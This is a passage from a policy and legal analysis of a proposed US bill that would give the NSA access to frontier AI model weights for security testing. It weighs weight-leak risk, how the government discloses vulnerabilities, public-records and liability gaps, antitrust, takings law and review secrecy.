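As a compromise, testers could use a sealed computer at a secure site. They could run the model, retrain it and measure its internal activity, but the machine would limit how much data could leave. If the weights filled two terabytes and the machine could send out 100 kilobytes a second, enough for thousands of words, copying the whole file would take about 231 days. A thief who used the entire allowance for 21 days would have about 9% of it. The limit would not stop an insider from walking out with the drives, so the site would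 also need encryption, guards and a rule that nobody works on the machine alone.

The government could start by testing models through an interface and demand deeper access only if the early results were alarming or suspiciously poor. Warner's bill skips this first step and would require the weights of every covered model.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. It found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, compliance checks and enforcement, and that security gaps are more common where any of these is weak. Its strictest option for AI developers includes protection against foreign states, in-person inspections and independent government attempts to break in.

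The study is about developers, but its reasoning applies equally to an agency that stores their weights, because a thief will target the least secure copy. Warner's bill puts the NSA in charge of the weights but does not set security requirements for its copy, arrange outside inspections, penalize leaks or require the NSA to delete the weights after the review. At the pace of early 2026, the agency could collect about 37 models a year from five competing companies, and a single break-in could expose them all.

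The NSA has better defences than almost anyone, but it has lost secrets before. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took many of its documents in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of its hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. The voluntary scheme is more careful on paper, since the White House order requires cybersecurity protections, safeguards against insiders and limits on how the government uses a model.

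### How risk grows with the number of partners

Suppose each partner has a chance *q* of leaking its access in a given year, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* partners in *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

The table assumes that *q* is 1%. Its rows roughly match Glasswing at its launch, Glasswing after its June expansion, and the organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak by September.

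| Partners | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12% | 39% |
| 200 | 15% | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 81% | 99% | Almost certain |

Nobody has measured how often partners leak confidential material. If each partner had a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 200 partners would be 18%. This calculation treats partners as independent, but they share contractors and login systems, so one break-in could expose several of them. That makes the chance of any leak lower than calculated, but a leak would do more damage.

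Giving more partners longer head starts would protect more infrastructure, but it is therefore also most likely to lead to leaks. The best remedy is to give each partner less information. At the 1% rate, 200 partners would produce two leaks a year on average. Those two leaks would expose 14 flaws if each partner held only the seven that affected its own products, whereas a single leak would expose all 1,400 if every partner held the full list. This is another reason to send small utilities findings and patches instead of giving them accounts.

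### Would the NSA report the flaws it finds?

Because the NSA hacks foreign systems, it could want both the flaws a new model finds and the model itself. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the agency as apparently using Anthropic's model for offence, while other institutions received it to build defences. Warner's bill presents the access as for testing, but does not expressly forbid the NSA from using the model for its own operations.

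A leaked hacking tool has already disrupted critical infrastructure. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool known as EternalBlue to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The hospitals had two months to install the patch, but they could have had years if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it.

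The NSA does not always prefer secrecy, though. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) says some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted vendors to know about them. The paper argues that the surge of flaws found by AI requires the government to change how it decides which ones to keep secret.

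The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a previously unknown flaw or keep it secret. The current rules date from November 2017. An agency that finds such a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to object to the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. They weigh how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Energy, Homeland Security and the CIA. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

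When the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. Even without a dispute, an operator could therefore lose more than two weeks of a 21-day head start. The process also handles few flaws. The government reported disclosing 39 through it in 2023. By comparison, Anthropic had sent more than 5,000 findings to maintainers by November 2026.

Warner's bill would order two studies of the process, both due within 90 days. One is the Director of National Intelligence's report on flaws that AI finds. The other would examine whether the process suits "artificial intelligence security vulnerabilities", which the bill defines as weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as ways past a model's safeguards. It would also examine whether using the process for these vulnerabilities would send vendors too many notices. If the process did not suit them and agencies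 judged that they needed review, the agencies would have 30 days to set up another process. Neither study would require the NSA to tell a vendor about a flaw in a pump controller.

Congress could make disclosure the default for any flaw the government finds using a model it gets under the mandate. The NSA would then need approval from an official outside the agency to keep a flaw secret, and the approval could expire when the model went on sale. The flaw would usually have less intelligence value by then anyway, because customers could use the same model to find it. The Decoder describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. However, this rule would give the NSA an incentive to exploit flaws quickly during the review, so the law would also need to limit what the agency could do with the model.

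### Public records and liability

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records but exempts classified material and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is exempt at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will do the same. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

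Warner's bill would exempt incident reports sent to NIST and security information shared under a separate NSA pilot programme from public disclosure, but it has no such exemption for model weights. This omission matters little while only the NSA holds the weights, because the agency's 1959 statute lets it withhold information about its activities. It would matter more if CAISSI or another civilian body got a copy.

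Many water utilities and some hospitals belong to local governments, which must answer requests under state records laws. A report on a town's vulnerable pumps might have to be released unless a state or federal exemption applied.

The main federal protection for such details is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. It prevents their release in response to public records requests and bars their direct use in civil lawsuits if the owner submitted them in good faith. But it covers only information that organisations voluntarily submit to CISA's programme. If an operator gave its network plans only to the NSA, the plans would not automatically qualify. And if Congress required operators to submit their plans, the submissions would no longer be voluntary.

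Liability protections also have gaps. The pilot programme in Warner's bill would protect AI companies from lawsuits over sharing information only if they provide AI services to the federal government. It would not protect a hospital or compensate a developer whose weights leaked from a government computer. The broader 2015 information-sharing law does not excuse a utility that learns of a flaw and fails to act.

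### Antitrust and early access

Developers that agree on who gets their models first, or delay releases together, could face claims that they are restraining competition. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the publication ProMarket raised this concern about Glasswing. The risk is lower when one company chooses its own customers than when several competitors agree on a list. Still, a security firm left out of Glasswing might complain that its rivals got a better tool.

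In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would let companies exchange information or help one another in good faith to reduce serious AI security risks, including cyber weapons, disruption of infrastructure and theft of model weights. They could also coordinate a delay in releasing or training a model after giving written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The public could not get that notice through a records request.

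To use the exemption, a company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The provision on sharing information does not permit boycotts, so a security firm left off the partner list could still argue that the list amounted to a boycott. The Attorney General or the commission could also ask a court to stop the cooperation, and the exemption would not apply if either decided that the companies were acting in bad faith. Officials would therefore have considerable power over companies that relied on the exemption.

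Under a mandate, developers would have less need for the exemption to delay releases, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with competitors. They might still need it to share a list of approved partners or warn one another about a stolen account.

### Does forced access take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The Court ruled that if Monsanto submitted data while the law promised confidentiality, the government could be taking property by disclosing or using it. The Court rejected Monsanto's claim for data submitted without that promise, because the company knew the terms and chose to submit the data anyway.

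A developer would therefore have a weak claim against a review that kept its weights secret and used them only for testing, because the weights would still be a valuable secret afterward. The claim would be stronger if officials gave the weights to a competitor or used the model for espionage without paying. But Warner's bill contains no express promise to keep the weights confidential, so the government could reply, as in *Monsanto*, that the developer had accepted the terms by choosing to sell a covered model.

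The developer's best answer comes from *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the court held that the government could not seize part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of letting him sell the rest. The court distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that selling dangerous pesticides was a privilege the government could attach conditions to, while selling raisins was not. A model that can break into a power station looks more like the pesticide, but a court might see ordinary software differently. Even a developer that won would normally get compensation, not the return of its secret.

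The bill could remove much of this uncertainty with one sentence promising to keep the weights confidential and use them only for testing. That promise would strengthen the public-records exemption and give developers a firmer basis for compensation if officials broke it.

### Secrecy and the right to appeal

Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. A classified threshold is harder to justify, because neither developers nor outsiders can check how the NSA applies it. Warner's board would be more open. It would give public notice of its meetings, but could close sessions that dealt with classified or proprietary material. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not explain how a developer would take part in a classified review of its own model.

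A federal appeals court dealt with similar secrecy in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), in which a company challenged a presidential order, issued on national security grounds, to give up its wind farm projects. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply. A developer could make the same argument under an approval rule. It would have a weaker case under Warner's bill, because the bill would let it release the model whatever the NSA found.

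A mandate could go further by letting lawyers and technical experts with security clearances examine the classified test on the developer's behalf. An independent panel could then decide whether the NSA had applied the test correctly. Showing the test to more people would raise the risk of a leak, but letting a few people read questions at a secure site is much less risky than making another copy of the weights.

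The public also needs some evidence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls for independent audits, compulsory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. A government review could publish totals that would not show attackers where to look, such as how many flaws testers had found, how many they had reported to vendors, how many the NSA had kept, and how often someone had gained access without permission.

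Microsoft's experience suggests why outsiders should see such figures. A ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished found that Mythos Preview had identified 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone, faster than engineers could fix them. Reporters learned this from a recording of an internal meeting. With that information, a hospital using SharePoint could have restricted outside access while it waited for patches.
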